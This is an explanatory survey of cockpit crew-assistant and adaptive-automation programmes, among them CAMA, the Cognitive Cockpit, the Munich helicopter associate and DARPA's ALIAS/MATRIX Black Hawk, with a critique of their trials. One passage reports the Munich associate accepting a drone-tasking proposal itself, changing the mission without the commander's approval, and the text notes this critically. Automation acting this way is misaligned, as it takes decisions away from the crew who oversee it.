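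The Army's next projects applied the technology to teams of manned and unmanned aircraft. According to the *Army RDT&E Budget Item Justification (R-2 Exhibit)* (U.S. Army, 2001), the Army had already demonstrated an Apache controlling the route and payload of a Hunter unmanned aircraft. It then began to combine this capability with cognitive decision aiding. For 2002 it planned to fly an Apache with a "Warfighter's Decision Aid" as part of the Hunter Standoff Killer Team, which would link the helicopter with unmanned aircraft, a command Black Hawk and Navy fighters.

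The original associate was meant to reduce the work of flying and fighting in one helicopter. A crew that also directs an unmanned aircraft has an extra job and may need an associate just to keep its workload the same, so the associate could succeed without reducing workload. The 1998 simulation did not test whether the help would be enough, since its crews had no unmanned aircraft.

Other projects used parts of the system. FlightGlobal's *The US Army's virtual cockpit technology offers to take the thinking out* describes an experimental cockpit in which the associate's software supplied a helmet display that used lasers to draw a three-dimensional map on the pilot's retina. Miller and Dorneich trace the Army's work on decision aids for ground vehicle crews to the programme.

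A more recent Army programme for future helicopters has similar aims but adds measurements of the pilot. Godfroy-Cooper, Miller and colleagues, in *Operator State Monitoring for Workload Prediction and Management*, describe a plan to adapt cockpit displays to the pilot's mental state, the current workload and the phase of the mission. In 2022 they reported an experiment in which five Army test pilots flew simulated medical evacuations in a Black Hawk in poor visibility. They varied the automation of the flight controls and the warnings about obstacles, and recorded the pilots' brain activity, heart rate, eye movements and control inputs. Their first analyses supported their choice of conditions for raising and lowering workload. The experiment was a step towards predicting workload in real time, which the displays would need to do to adapt to it.

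## European crew assistants for military aircraft

European programmes built crew assistants for military aircraft at about the same time as the American ones, but relied on different evidence to decide when software should step in. German software compared the crew's behaviour with a flight plan. British software also measured the pilot's mental state, while French researchers put much of their early effort into studying how pilots reason. A later German system, for helicopter crews who command drones, estimates workload from the tasks each crew member is doing.

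### Onken's two requirements

Reiner Onken, an engineer at the German armed forces' university in Munich, proposed two requirements for automation in 1993. Lenz and Onken (2000), in *Pilot's assistant in tactical transport missions*, used them to design the Crew Assistant Military Aircraft, or CAMA:

1. The system must represent the full flight situation and guide the crew's attention to the objectively most urgent task.
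2. If the crew is still overloaded, the system must turn the situation into one that the crew can handle normally.

Suppose a transport crew is busy with the radio when a new missile site appears near its route. Under the first requirement, the software draws the crew's attention to the site. If the crew then has too much to do, the second requirement applies, and the software might calculate a safer route for the crew to accept.

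The order matters because pointing out a task, unlike taking it over, leaves it with the crew. A simple workload trigger would take a task away as soon as the load was high, even if the crew only needed to know what to do next. But ranking tasks "objectively" is hard for the software, which has to consider every task the crew faces. If the crew has just heard on the radio that friendly troops have captured the missile site, and the software has no record of it, the software's ranking will be wrong.

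### Error or intention

Onken's group first applied the requirements to civil flying in the Cockpit Assistant System, or CASSY. Gerlach and Onken describe it in the proceedings of a 1994 workshop, published by Wright Laboratory. CASSY and CAMA both monitor the pilot in roughly this way:

1. The software generates a flight plan for the crew to accept or change.
2. From the plan, it works out what the pilot should be doing now. One model contains the procedures in pilot handbooks and air traffic rules, and another contains the habits of the individual pilot.
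3. It compares the pilot's behaviour with these expectations and ignores differences within set tolerances.
4. If the difference is larger, it checks whether the behaviour fits a known intention, such as abandoning a landing or flying around a thunderstorm.
5. If an intention fits, the software changes its plan. Otherwise it treats the behaviour as an error, warns the pilot and, in CAMA, proposes a correction.

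Pilot's Associate searched for the goal behind each action. The German software has less to infer because it looks for an explanation only when the pilot departs from the plan. However, it can recognise only the intentions its designers anticipated, so it may classify a clever response to an unforeseen problem as a mistake.

The software can misclassify a deviation in two ways, with very different consequences:

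| | Software treats it as an error | Software treats it as an intention |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot made a mistake | The pilot gets a useful warning | The plan changes to fit the mistake, with no warning |
| The pilot meant to do it | The pilot gets a needless warning | The plan changes without the pilot having to enter anything |

Adapting the plan to a pilot's mistake is more dangerous than giving a needless warning, which is only annoying. For example, a pilot might misread a heading and turn the wrong way when a thunderstorm is ahead. The software could assume the pilot is avoiding the storm and plan a new route in the wrong direction, and the pilot's only clue would be the changed line on the map. Designers should therefore require stronger evidence that a turn is intentional when the new course leads towards high ground or a known threat.

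### Trials of CASSY and CAMA

CASSY flew for eleven hours in June 1994 in a German research aircraft. The flights went from Braunschweig to Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hannover, where the crew practised abandoning a landing before returning. Simulators could not reproduce the dense air traffic at these airports. Gerlach and Onken report that CASSY incorporated every air traffic instruction into its plan and detected pilot errors, some of them deliberate. They also report that it occasionally gave wrong warnings, none of them critical, but do not say how many.

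CAMA added tactical functions for military transports. One of its planners used terrain, known threats and the aircraft's performance to find the low-level route with the best chance of survival. The planner took only a few seconds, and the crew could accept, change or reject the route.

Ten German Air Force transport pilots tested CAMA in a simulator in November 1997 and May 1998. Each flew the same kind of mission three times. The pilot took off, followed air traffic instructions to a corridor into hostile territory, flew low past missile sites to a drop zone and returned. Along the way the researchers added bad weather, crossing traffic, a changed exit corridor and a new destination.

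The pilots rated CAMA from 1 (best) to 7 (worst) on several questions, including whether they understood its actions and whether it made them aware of their own mistakes. According to Lenz and Onken, they thought it increased flight safety, mission efficiency and the probability of survival. These opinions are encouraging, but Lenz and Onken describe no flights without CAMA for comparison.

A companion study of the trials used eye tracking and recorded data for a more objective analysis, but Lenz and Onken report none of its results. Eye tracking suits Onken's first requirement well because researchers could measure how long a pilot takes to look at a new missile site with and without the assistant. In *The Cognitive Cockpit Assistant Systems CASSY/CAMA* (1999), Onken claimed that designers could quantify how well a cockpit met the requirements of human-centred automation.

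In March 2000, experienced air force transport pilots flew with CAMA in the same research aircraft that had carried CASSY. The flights included low-level sections, and the researchers planned more flights for that November. Lenz and Onken call the tests successful but report no measurements from them. The flights are therefore evidence that CAMA worked in the air, but they do not show whether it improved the crews' performance.

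### The British Cognitive Cockpit

British researchers had already found that pilots would accept an assistant's help with some tasks but not others. A five-year programme that began in 1988 built the Mission Management Aid, which helped manage a simulated attack aircraft's position, time, fuel and electronic warfare. For example, when headquarters delayed an attack by three minutes, the software suggested flying an orbit to lose the time. The nine aircrew who assessed the system gave fairly consistent responses about its usefulness, but they were concerned about letting it choose defences or aim weapons automatically.

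The Cognitive Cockpit project, which began in the late 1990s, also drew on the older idea of a safety net, a system that would take control if a pilot lost consciousness or became disoriented and return it when the pilot recovered. Taylor, Brown and Dickson (2002), in *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, recall that aircrew were cautious about the idea and that overriding the pilot's authority "proved hard to sell". The project therefore looked for ways to help before an override became necessary.

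Its software had three parts. One assessed the aircraft and its surroundings and recommended actions. Another, the Cognition Monitor, estimated the pilot's state. The third, the Tasking Interface Manager, combined their results with the mission plan and managed which tasks the software would do.

The Cognition Monitor combined four kinds of evidence:

- signals from the body, such as brain activity, heart rate and breathing
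- behaviour, such as where the pilot was looking and which controls the pilot was using
- ratings of how demanding particular tasks felt
- the context, including the aircraft's movement and the threats around it

Taylor and colleagues use a common illusion to explain the benefit of combining data on the aircraft, the pilot's actions and the pilot's brain activity. When a jet accelerates with its nose down, the forces on the pilot's inner ear can make the flight feel level. A pilot who looks outside will notice the mistake, but one studying a map may not. Aircraft data can reveal the dive, the pilot's use of the map suggests that the pilot is looking down, and brain activity may indicate heavy visual and spatial work. Together, these sources suggest that the pilot is unlikely to notice the dive, which no single source could establish.

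Disorientation accounted for about 20 per cent of the US Air Force's worst accidents from 1991 to 2000, which killed 60 people and cost more than $1.4 billion. Taylor and colleagues argued that preventing disorientation would avoid these losses, but they based this argument on an imagined mission. A real monitor would miss some cases and raise some false alarms.

Pilots controlled the automation through a scheme called Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks. Before the mission, the pilot could choose among six levels, from fully manual to fully automatic. At the levels in between, the software gave advice only when asked, offered advice unprompted, acted if the pilot agreed, or acted unless the pilot objected. The pilot could set different levels for different tasks, like a set of contracts. For example, a pilot might let the software release flares automatically but require it to get approval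 before changing the route.

Like the advance authorisation in the US Army's helicopter associate, this approach lets pilots decide before they get busy but requires them to predict what the mission will need.

The defence research company QinetiQ tested the system with six pilots in a simulator based on the F-16, as Adams (2005) reports in *Empathetic Avionics*. The pilots flew six air-to-ground missions, and the software raised the level of automation as their mental load increased. It could switch on the defences or the targeting pod, or set the master arm switch, which readies the weapons to fire. Blair Dickson, who led the work, said the assistance seemed to improve survival but more trials were needed to confirm this. With so few pilots, even a real improvement would be hard to distinguish from the effects of luck and practice.

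### France's Copilote Électronique

France's defence procurement agency started Copilote Électronique in 1986, the year work began on Pilot's Associate. The programme aimed to put an electronic crew member in combat aircraft by about 2010, to assist pilots rather than replace them. The software would sort through large amounts of information, show the pilot what mattered, suggest a few actions and check the consequences of the one the pilot chose.

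Thierry Joubert and colleagues describe the project in the 1994 workshop proceedings that also cover CASSY. By then France's aerospace medicine institute had studied Mirage F1 reconnaissance pilots and drawn up rules for the designers. According to one rule, pilots often choose a compromise between the ideal response and one they have time to think through. An optimal plan is therefore useless if the pilot can't understand it in time. Other rules required the assistant to anticipate problems, adapt to each pilot's working habits and recognise its own limits.

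The first rule is a useful test for the other European systems. A pilot might need twenty seconds to check a route that CAMA calculated in three, so a slightly riskier route along a familiar valley could be the better suggestion.

Five companies divided the work. Dassault Aviation was responsible for the interface and for assessing the pilot, Sagem covered the aircraft's systems, and Sextant Avionique covered the mission. Matra handled threats in the air, and Dassault Électronique handled those on the ground. Agreeing on this division was difficult because the companies' skills overlapped and each had its own goals and methods. The parts also needed a common language for plans and goals, which Joubert and colleagues considered one of the hardest technical problems.

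In spring 1994 the project began a three-year phase to develop an assistant for a version of the Rafale fighter due to enter service in 2004. The phase was to end with a ground-based simulation of strike and escort missions that did not have to run in strict real time. Even if the phase fully succeeded, engineers would still have had to make the software fast enough for an aircraft, a problem that had also slowed Pilot's Associate. Joubert and colleagues, writing at the start of the phase, describe a design and its rationale but report no results with pilots.

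### Helicopter crews with drones to command

Axel Schulte and Yannick Brand developed a newer associate at the Munich university for a transport helicopter whose crew also commands reconnaissance drones. The commander plans the mission and directs the drones, whose own software lets them carry out instructions such as "scout this route". This leaves the commander less attention for the helicopter, so the pilot flying has to do more of the work of operating it alone.

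Brand and Schulte (2021), in *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews*, start from an extended version of Onken's requirements. The associate should leave the crew alone for as long as possible. If necessary, it should direct the crew's attention to the most important task, then simplify the situation. It should take over a task only as a last resort, when the crew member cannot do it and the consequences of failure would be too serious.

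To follow these rules, the associate must identify which tasks are causing the workload. It infers what each person is doing from eye movements, speech and use of the controls. Each task in its database has eight scores for the demands it makes. Seeing, hearing and thinking each have one score for spatial information and one for verbal information, and responding has one score for hand and one for voice.

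The associate combines these scores using Wickens's multiple-resource theory, which predicts more interference between tasks that need the same resource. Here is a simplified example with invented scores:

| Demand | Flying the takeoff | Finding the helicopter on the map | Listening to the radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing, spatial | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Hearing, verbal | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Thinking, spatial | 2 | 2 | 0 |
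| Thinking, verbal | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Responding by hand | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose each demand that two tasks share adds 3 points, and smaller conflicts add nothing. Flying the takeoff while listening to the radio scores 8 + 5 = 13. Flying it while studying the map scores 8 + 5 + 3 + 3 = 19, because both tasks need spatial vision and spatial thinking. If overload begins at 16, only the second combination causes overload, although the map and the radio are equally demanding on their own.

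The associate predicts future workload in the same way. It breaks the mission plan into small tasks, places them on a timeline according to how long they take, and calculates the load at each point. If it predicts that in two minutes the commander will be overloaded by replanning the mission while supervising a drone, it can act before the overload begins. Because the prediction depends on the plan, it cannot account for a sudden attack or a system failure.

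Three kinds of trigger can prompt the associate to consider helping: a task that the crew has neglected, a present or predicted workload peak, and a critical event such as a new threat. It then chooses how much help to give:

| Situation | What the associate does |
|---|---|
| The crew is dealing with the problem and can cope | Leaves the crew alone |
| The crew has overlooked the problem but has capacity to solve it | Displays a message and highlights the relevant objects |
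| The crew is overloaded, or solving the problem would overload it | Offers a solution at the press of a button, or raises the level of automation |
| The crew cannot cope and the risk is high | Does the task, announces it aloud and adds it to a list on the display |

Before choosing between the second and third rows, the software adds the missing task to the crew's current ones and recalculates the workload. It could use the same calculation to avoid handing back a task that the pilot still cannot manage.

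### Landing lights, a checklist and a forgotten drone

In one simulated mission, the pilot flying accidentally switched on the landing lights over an area that might have enemy troops. The associate detected the mistake and estimated that low-level flying left the pilot little capacity for another manual task, so it offered a button on the control stick as a shortcut. The pilot pressed it, and the software turned off the lights.

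In a more dangerous case, a heavily loaded helicopter took off as enemy troops approached from the south. The pilot needed more power than the engines could sustain continuously, and the planned route soon turned sharply north. While flying the takeoff and finding the helicopter's position on the map, the pilot had not done the after-takeoff checklist, which also switches on the electronic defences. The associate changed the checklist from manual to automatic. Afterwards, the pilot gave 6 out of 7 for feeling supported and 5 out of 7 for how clear the type of intervention was.

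Another intervention helped a commander who had forgotten to send a drone to scout the next part of the route. The commander was busy with another drone, and the associate predicted a workload peak. It had the planning software propose the missing task, then accepted the proposal itself because the task was urgent. The commander found this very helpful, but the two programs had changed the mission without waiting for the commander's approval.

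### What the helicopter pilots thought

Brand and Schulte tested the associate with seven experienced military helicopter pilots, who averaged about 3,900 flight hours. They formed four crews, with one pilot taking part twice, once as commander and once as pilot flying. After about two days of training, the crews flew six missions over three days, and the missions lasted 46 minutes on average. The crews had three drones to command, and their tasks included moving troops, evacuating casualties and rescuing people from hostile territory.

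The researchers deliberately made the missions stressful, because trained pilots make few mistakes under a normal workload. The crews then reviewed 45 of the associate's interventions:

| Pilots' judgement | Share of interventions |
|---|---|
| The intervention was useful | 87% |
| They felt supported | 84% |
| The type of intervention suited the situation | 93% |
| They clearly understood the type of intervention | 78% |
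| The timing was appropriate | 78% |
| The associate took away too much work | 11% |
| The associate did not help enough | 14% |

These ratings are good for software that often acts on its own initiative, but pilots did not clearly understand the type of intervention in about ten of the 45 cases. They also found the associate hard to predict, and occasionally a pilot and the associate started the same task at the same time. Brand and Schulte suggest announcing in advance who will do what.

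They also report that the associate several times prevented the loss of the simulated helicopter, for instance by lowering the landing gear just before touchdown. This is stronger evidence than the ratings because it concerns events in the mission. However, every crew had the associate throughout, and people may check less carefully when they know that software will catch a forgotten task, so some of the errors it corrected might not have happened without it. Flying similar missions with the associate switched off would help to test this, and comparing the associate with a good checklist alarm would show whether the workload estimates justified their complexity.

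The associate also differs from the Cognitive Cockpit in who sets its limits. Brand and Schulte let the software take over when its assessment of risk and workload justifies it, and do not describe pilots authorising individual tasks beforehand. Few pilots would object to the software operating the landing gear on this basis. For tasks that change the mission, such as sending out a drone, combining the two designs would be better, so that the associate assesses when help is needed but acts only within limits the crew has agreed.

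### Fighter cockpits, from eye tracking to drones

The Munich group has since applied similar ideas to fighters. The University of the Bundeswehr Munich's *MUM-T testing in the jet simulator "Pilot-in-the-Loop"* (2019) describes four weeks of experiments that November on adaptive assistance and different degrees of drone autonomy, with two German Air Force pilots taking part each week. The announcement came out during the tests and gives no results.

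In *Fighter Cockpit Adaption to Online Situation Awareness Measurement*, Schwerd and Schulte used eye tracking to estimate what a fighter pilot was aware of. If the pilot seemed to have missed something relevant, the system gave an alert. However, eye tracking cannot show whether a pilot has understood what they looked at.

Eye-tracking measurements are not very precise either. *Interaction-based Implicit Calibration of Eye-Tracking* describes a way to calibrate an eye tracker from a pilot's normal use of the cockpit, without a separate procedure. With seven pilot candidates, the method's median accuracy on different cockpit displays was between 2 and 4 degrees, depending on the number of interactions. On a screen 70 centimetres away, that is an error of about 2.5 to 5 centimetres, enough to confuse two neighbouring symbols on a map.

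Several European projects active in 2025 worked on estimating the pilot's state:

- MOREALIS, which closed in May 2025, produced a prototype that monitors the pilot and the aircraft and intervenes when safety requires it. The University of the Bundeswehr Munich's *MOREALIS closing event* (2025) reports a demonstration of the cockpit but no trial results.
- EPIIC, a fighter-cockpit project, published a method for predicting how pilots perform when something startles them, according to the aviation research network EASN. It also presented research on AI and new ways for pilots to interact with the cockpit.
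- Sammito, Hamann and colleagues (2025), in *Psychophysiological measurements of mental workload for military pilots*, studied bodily measures of workload in a simulator. They want to use such measures in adaptive automation for future fighters that fly with drones, but first need to establish that the measures reliably distinguish different levels of workload.

None of this work compares a crew using adaptive automation with one using a good fixed system. The French-led STAR-SKY study of 2026 came closer by comparing an AI's suggestions with an ordinary autopilot, but its preliminary results were too limited to settle the question.

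Other designers are working on how a fighter pilot would direct the drones. Laudien's *Mixed Reality based Mission Management for the Next Generation Fighter* proposes showing mission information in mixed reality, which adds computer images to the pilot's view, because a fighter cockpit has little room for more screens. The pilot would give the drones tasks instead of steering them, as in the Munich helicopter. This is still a concept, but Mobility Engineering Technology's *Are Military Avionics Systems Ready for Artificial Intelligence?* reports that an AI agent has already controlled a Gripen E fighter in flight.

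## ALIAS and the optionally piloted Black Hawk

The American and European associate systems helped crews but did not make them smaller. In 2014 DARPA began the Aircrew Labor In-Cockpit Automation System (ALIAS) programme to let existing aircraft fly with fewer people. ALIAS was to be a removable kit that could do much of a crew member's job. The programme led to an optionally piloted Black Hawk, which can fly with a full crew, a reduced crew or nobody aboard.

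### A kit in place of a crew member

New avionics and software can cost tens of millions of dollars per aircraft, according to DARPA's *ALIAS Seeks to Provide Portable, Flexible Advanced Autopilot Capabilities* (2014), so old aircraft get new automation slowly. DARPA wanted a kit that engineers could adapt quickly to different types of aircraft. The kit would fly a planned mission from takeoff to landing, even if some of the aircraft's systems failed. The pilot would become a "mission supervisor" who gave instructions by touch or voice.

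Engineers had to connect the ALIAS kit with few changes to the aircraft, so DARPA suggested keeping most of the equipment in the cockpit. They also needed a fast way to give the software each new aircraft's procedures and flying characteristics. Finally, they had to design controls for a pilot who no longer did the routine tasks "that demand constant vigilance".

That last goal is harder than it sounds, because someone still has to notice when the software holds the wrong height. In the engine-gauge experiments, people missed most of the automation's failures when they had other work to do, and aircrew supervising a mission would also have other work.

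In 2015 DARPA awarded contracts to Aurora Flight Sciences, Lockheed Martin and Sikorsky, a helicopter maker that Lockheed Martin bought later that year.

### Aurora's robot arm and Sikorsky's MATRIX

Aurora put a robot where the copilot would sit. Smithsonian Magazine's *Siri, Land the Plane* describes the company's demonstration in a Boeing 737 simulator. A robot arm operated the dials and switches of the autopilot and automatic landing system, while a camera on the arm checked the settings. The arm also moved the throttles and, after touchdown, engaged reverse thrust on one engine at a time. Jessica Duda, who ran the project for Aurora, said the company had 30 days to adapt the system to a new type of aircraft, and that fitting it to another aircraft with an identical cockpit would then take less than a day.

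The equipment in the 737 simulator weighed 44 pounds. A version in a Cessna Caravan weighed 250 pounds, about as much as the copilot and seat it replaced.

Aurora Flight Sciences (2017) reported that the 737 landing relied on the airliner's own automatic landing system, so the robot was mostly operating automation that the aircraft already had. In a twin-engine Diamond DA42, Aurora's system made a fully automated landing on an imaginary site at 3,000 feet, with a safety pilot watching. Aurora claimed a "significant reduction of crew workload" but gave no measurements.

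A robot arm can operate switches that have no electronic connection, and a pilot can see it move, which might make its actions easier to follow than those of software. But it operates the controls one at a time, and it takes up a seat that a second pilot may need on a harder mission.

According to DARPA's *ALIAS Pushes the Envelope on Aircraft Automation* (2016), Sikorsky's system, MATRIX, fitted under the cabin floor and connected to the aircraft's mechanical, electrical and diagnostic systems. Each company had by then flown its system on two aircraft. DARPA chose Sikorsky for the third and final phase.

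Sikorsky's test helicopter, a modified S-76, kept its mechanical controls. *Sikorsky Demos Autonomy As Key To Its Urban Air Vision* (2019) describes how MATRIX moved those controls through electric servos and clutches. Sikorsky's Black Hawk retrofit completely removed the mechanical flight controls, according to a company announcement carried by the aviation site 50SkyShades. The Black Hawk instead uses a fly-by-wire system, in which computers turn the pilot's movements into electrical commands.

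DARPA's original idea was a removable kit, and in 2016 the agency reported that installing and removing it did not affect an aircraft's airworthiness. Replacing a helicopter's control system, by contrast, is a permanent conversion, even if the Army can apply the same conversion across a fleet.

### From a goal on a tablet to a landing

The journalist Adams (2019), in *What is it like to fly a helicopter with a tablet?*, flew the S-76 after about 45 minutes of instruction, with no previous experience of flying helicopters. Together with Sikorsky's descriptions, the flight shows how MATRIX carries out an order:

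1. The operator taps a destination on the tablet's map, loads a flight plan, or sets a speed, height and direction. Mark Ward, the project's lead test pilot, compares this in Rotor & Wing's *Matrix* to telling the aircraft to go to one place and do something there, instead of entering every waypoint.
2. The software calculates a route and an approach. The operator can edit the plan before or during the flight.
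3. The operator taps "execute". In Adams's flight, the helicopter lifted off a few seconds later and settled into a hover at 60 feet.
4. The software flies the route while its cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, scan for obstacles. It also looks for suitable landing sites and calculates an approach to each in case it needs one.
5. If the operator enters a new goal, the software plans again from the helicopter's current position.

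By the end of 2016, DARPA had seen ALIAS respond to simulated failures on the ground. Ward explains that with a pilot aboard, the software can diagnose a fault and propose an emergency procedure, but the pilot must approve shutting down anything critical. This is level 5 on Sheridan's scale.

Some failures leave no time for approval. If a helicopter loses its engines, the pilot must quickly lower the rotor blades' angle so that air flowing up through the rotor keeps it turning. Ward describes software that could recalculate the best landing site several times a second and always be ready to make the first control movements. Sikorsky had tested this in simulation. With nobody aboard, the software has to carry out every emergency procedure by itself, so an optionally piloted helicopter needs different rules for the same failure depending on who is in it.

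### How the pilot takes control and gives it back

The pilot interrupts MATRIX in the S-76 by moving the conventional flight controls. Adams reports that the override takes effect at once and lasts until the pilot lets go. The software then either resumes the programmed mission or holds the latest heading and attitude (the aircraft's tilt).

The pilot can also steer without interrupting MATRIX, using two small hand controllers called inceptors. One moves the helicopter forwards, backwards and sideways. The software works out how to move the rotor controls and steadies the helicopter when the pilot releases the inceptors.

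If the automation malfunctions, the S-76's safety pilot can disconnect it and fly with the mechanical controls. Pilots of the converted Black Hawk cannot do this, because even manual flying goes through the fly-by-wire computers. A switch in the Black Hawk's cockpit sets the aircraft for two, one or zero pilots.

A pilot can delegate by letting go of the controls, which is much quicker than calling a play from a playbook but can be ambiguous. For example, a pilot might turn 30 degrees right to keep clear of another helicopter, then let go. The aircraft stays clear if MATRIX holds the latest heading, but if MATRIX resumes the mission, the aircraft may turn back towards the route and the other traffic. The sensors might detect the danger, but the pilot still needs to know which response to expect.

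F-15E crews avoid this kind of confusion by saying who has the aircraft and waiting for an answer. Making this clear is even more important with MATRIX, because someone on the ground may also take control. Popular Science's *What’s it’s like to fly an 11,500-pound experimental helicopter (with zero experience)* describes a flight in which staff in a vehicle below took control.

*Sikorsky Demos Autonomy As Key To Its Urban Air Vision* reports that MATRIX would not let the S-76 fly into an obstacle, even if the pilot commanded it. This seems to conflict with Adams's account, in which the pilot can override the software just by moving the controls. The likely explanation is that commands from the tablet and inceptors go through MATRIX, while the conventional controls bypass it. It is less clear how this works in a Black Hawk with no mechanical controls. Ward wrote that future software might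 block a pilot's input "in extreme cases", depending on the level of autonomy the pilot had chosen.

### What the test flights demonstrated

The early flights tested whether people could easily direct the system. DARPA (2018) describes an hour-long demonstration in October 2018, in which the Army test pilot Carl Ott flew the S-76 with a tablet he had first used three days before. The flight included low-level flying, landing in confined areas, choosing landing sites and avoiding wires. Breaking Defense's *DARPA, Army Test Optionally Manned Helicopter (It’s Not A.I.)* (2018) reports that a non-pilot also operated the aircraft for almost an hour after 45 minutes of training. That flight suggests the controls are easy to learn, but because test pilots were aboard, it doesn't show whether a novice could handle an emergency.

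Sikorsky then moved the technology to its own Black Hawk, an older UH-60A. Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky and DARPA Fly OPV Black Hawk With Supervised Autonomy* describes a flight the helicopter completed under supervised autonomy before it flew with no one aboard.

The optionally piloted Black Hawk first flew with nobody aboard on 5 February 2022 at Fort Campbell, Kentucky. According to Lockheed Martin's *Safe, Reliable, and Uninhabited* (2022), a pilot turned the cockpit switch from two to zero and got out. The helicopter completed its pre-flight checklist, started its engines and took off. It flew through an imaginary city, rerouting around buildings that existed only in simulated sensor data. After more manoeuvres, it landed and shut itself down.

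DARPA's programme page, *ALIAS*, also gives the uninhabited flight's length as 30 minutes. Defense One's *Autonomous Black Hawk Tests Will Pave the Way For Future Unmanned Missions* (2022) put it at about 10 minutes and reported two test flights that day, which may explain the difference. DARPA (2026) later added that the system had responded to simulated failures, which Lockheed Martin's account does not mention.

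Later demonstrations gave the helicopter more useful work:

- In October 2022, at the Army's Project Convergence exercise, the Black Hawk carried cargo inside and slung underneath with nobody aboard. Lockheed Martin's *DARPA Taps Sikorsky to Add Autonomy to U.S. Army-Owned Black Hawk Helicopter* (2024) describes these as resupply missions.
- In July 2024, operators in the cabin and on the ground directed it by entering goals on a tablet. That October, Sikorsky controlled it from 300 miles away, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Army Receives DARPA’s Optionally Piloted H-60Mx Black Hawk* (2026).
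- In August 2025, a National Guard soldier who was not a pilot used a tablet to direct cargo missions, a parachute drop and a medical evacuation drill during an exercise in Michigan. The Aviationist thought safety pilots might have been aboard.
- Soon afterwards, a US Marine Corps team tasked the helicopter from eight miles away to take off and deliver a slung load. The team also watched MATRIX fly missions in a simulator, which military pilots then flew by hand with MATRIX as a virtual copilot. Lockheed Martin's *Demonstrating MATRIX Flight Autonomy to the U.S. Marine Corps* (2025) reports no scores for either.

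By August 2025 the Black Hawk had flown more than 700 hours autonomously, which is a lot for an experimental system but too little to establish that it is safe. Even if it had a serious failure every 233 hours on average, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of flying 700 hours without one. Ruling out a failure rate that no army could accept would take much longer testing.

### The Army's own helicopter

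In October 2024 DARPA awarded Sikorsky $6 million to fit MATRIX to an experimental Army Black Hawk, a UH-60M that already had fly-by-wire controls. Sikorsky installed MATRIX in 2025, and the Army received the finished H-60Mx on 19 March 2026.

*US Army soars into future with delivery of first autonomous-ready Black Hawk* (U.S. Army, 2026) describes the Army's plans to use the H-60Mx to test control from the ground, complex autonomous missions, and ways to make soldiers safer and more effective. The helicopter is also the main testbed for a programme to develop an autonomy kit for the Army's hundreds of Black Hawks. By early December 2026, the Army did not appear to have published any results from the H-60Mx tests.

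In *Autonomous Black Hawk Demonstrates Obstacle Avoidance*, Ryan (2026) reports a more recent flight by another Army-backed Black Hawk, Near Earth Autonomy's RUC-60, in Tennessee on 19 November. The helicopter followed terrain at 300 feet, avoided obstacles and checked rough landing areas for slopes and other hazards. Operators more than 45 nautical miles away ordered it to hold. The company plans more flights in 2027. The RUC-60 is an optionally piloted cargo helicopter that its makers intend to carry up to 8,000 pounds without a crew, so its success would provide little evidence about how software should share work with a pilot.

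Sikorsky's proposed upgrades to keep Black Hawks in service past 2050 also include autonomy software, according to Aviation Week's *Sikorsky Outlines New Black Hawk Upgrade Plans*.

### Who moves the tasks

Most changes in who flies the aircraft start with a person:

| Change | Who starts it |
|---|---|
| MATRIX begins flying towards a goal | The operator, by pressing "execute" |
| The pilot takes over | The pilot, by moving the controls |
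| MATRIX resumes flying | The pilot, by letting go |
| A ground operator takes over or sends a new order | The ground operator |
| A critical system shuts down after a fault, with a pilot aboard | MATRIX proposes it and the pilot decides |
| MATRIX blocks a command to fly into an obstacle | MATRIX |

ALIAS is therefore mainly adaptable automation. Ward writes that the level of automation "will always be up to you, the pilot", and Sikorsky calls the approach pilot-directed autonomy. When MATRIX changes its route to avoid a building, it adapts the plan but not the division of work, because it was already flying the aircraft.

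The last row is closer to adaptive automation, because an event causes the software to limit what the pilot can do. Sikorsky also expected to need an automatic landing in case the pilot became incapacitated. But none of the descriptions of MATRIX includes a workload trigger. A pilot who is too busy to fly has to recognise the problem and hand over the flying. The pilot can do this easily by letting go of the controls, but that doesn't hand over the radio work or the search for a target.

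*Army successfully tests in-flight life-saving system for incapacitated pilots* (Mack, 2025) describes a separate Army test of a more adaptive arrangement. Ott and another test pilot flew a Black Hawk in which an armband monitored the pilot's vital signs. The armband's readings went to the Army's own autonomous flight system, so that the helicopter could return to base if the pilot became incapacitated. Incapacitation is a much easier trigger to justify than high workload, because an unconscious pilot cannot fly. A false alarm would still take a healthy pilot off the mission, so the pilot would need a way to cancel the alarm.

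### The RASCAL comparison

Years before ALIAS made the first Black Hawk flight with nobody aboard, in 2022, the Army had tested pilot-selectable autonomy on another Black Hawk, a flying laboratory called RASCAL. The U.S. Army's *Army Black Hawk flies autonomously over California* describes a two-hour flight in which RASCAL sensed the terrain, avoided threats and planned its own path. Lockheed Martin was therefore wrong to call the 2022 flight the first time a UH-60 had flown autonomously.

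*Flight Test Results for a New Mission-Adaptive Autonomy System* (Whalley, Goerzen and colleagues, 2016) describes tests in which RASCAL's pilots could switch between autonomous and manual control or redirect the automation at any time. They could also share control with it, and displays showed its status and planned actions. Despite the name "mission-adaptive", this was adaptable automation, as in ALIAS.

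The tests compared three configurations:

| Configuration | Who planned the path | Who flew it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Pilot | Pilot |
| Display only | Software, which showed guidance | Pilot |
| Full autonomy | Software, with changes from the pilot | Software or pilot, as the pilot chose |

The pilots flew in simulated poor visibility over a city with controlled airspace, and at low level in mountains where threats appeared unexpectedly. The autonomy had to improve on a baseline that was already easy to fly, because its manual controls held the helicopter's attitude when the pilot let go.

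Comparing the baseline with the display-only configuration isolates the benefit of better guidance, and comparing display-only with full autonomy, that of having software fly the aircraft. Neither the ALIAS demonstrations nor the simulator study of the Army's earlier associate, which left out task reallocation, separated these effects. The abstract does not report which configuration worked best. Because the three configurations differed in automation and not in crew size, even a clear advantage for full autonomy would not have shown that one pilot could replace two.

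Goerzen, Takahashi and colleagues, from the same group, continued this work in *Hierarchal Planning Demonstrated in Autonomous Flight*, combining a planner that accounts for risk along the route with one that senses and avoids obstacles.

### Could one pilot with MATRIX replace two?

The 2022 flights are strong evidence that a Black Hawk can complete some missions with nobody aboard, but much weaker evidence that a smaller crew can do the work of a full one. Flights without a pilot aboard cannot test whether the automation would confuse a pilot or keep one informed. Crew members flying low at night also watch for traffic, talk to controllers, deal with passengers and check one another's decisions.

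Sikorsky's engineers recognised that working with people was the harder part. Igor Cherepinsky, who led the company's autonomy work, told Adams that getting the interface right was "really hard" because operators have to tell the software what they want it to do.

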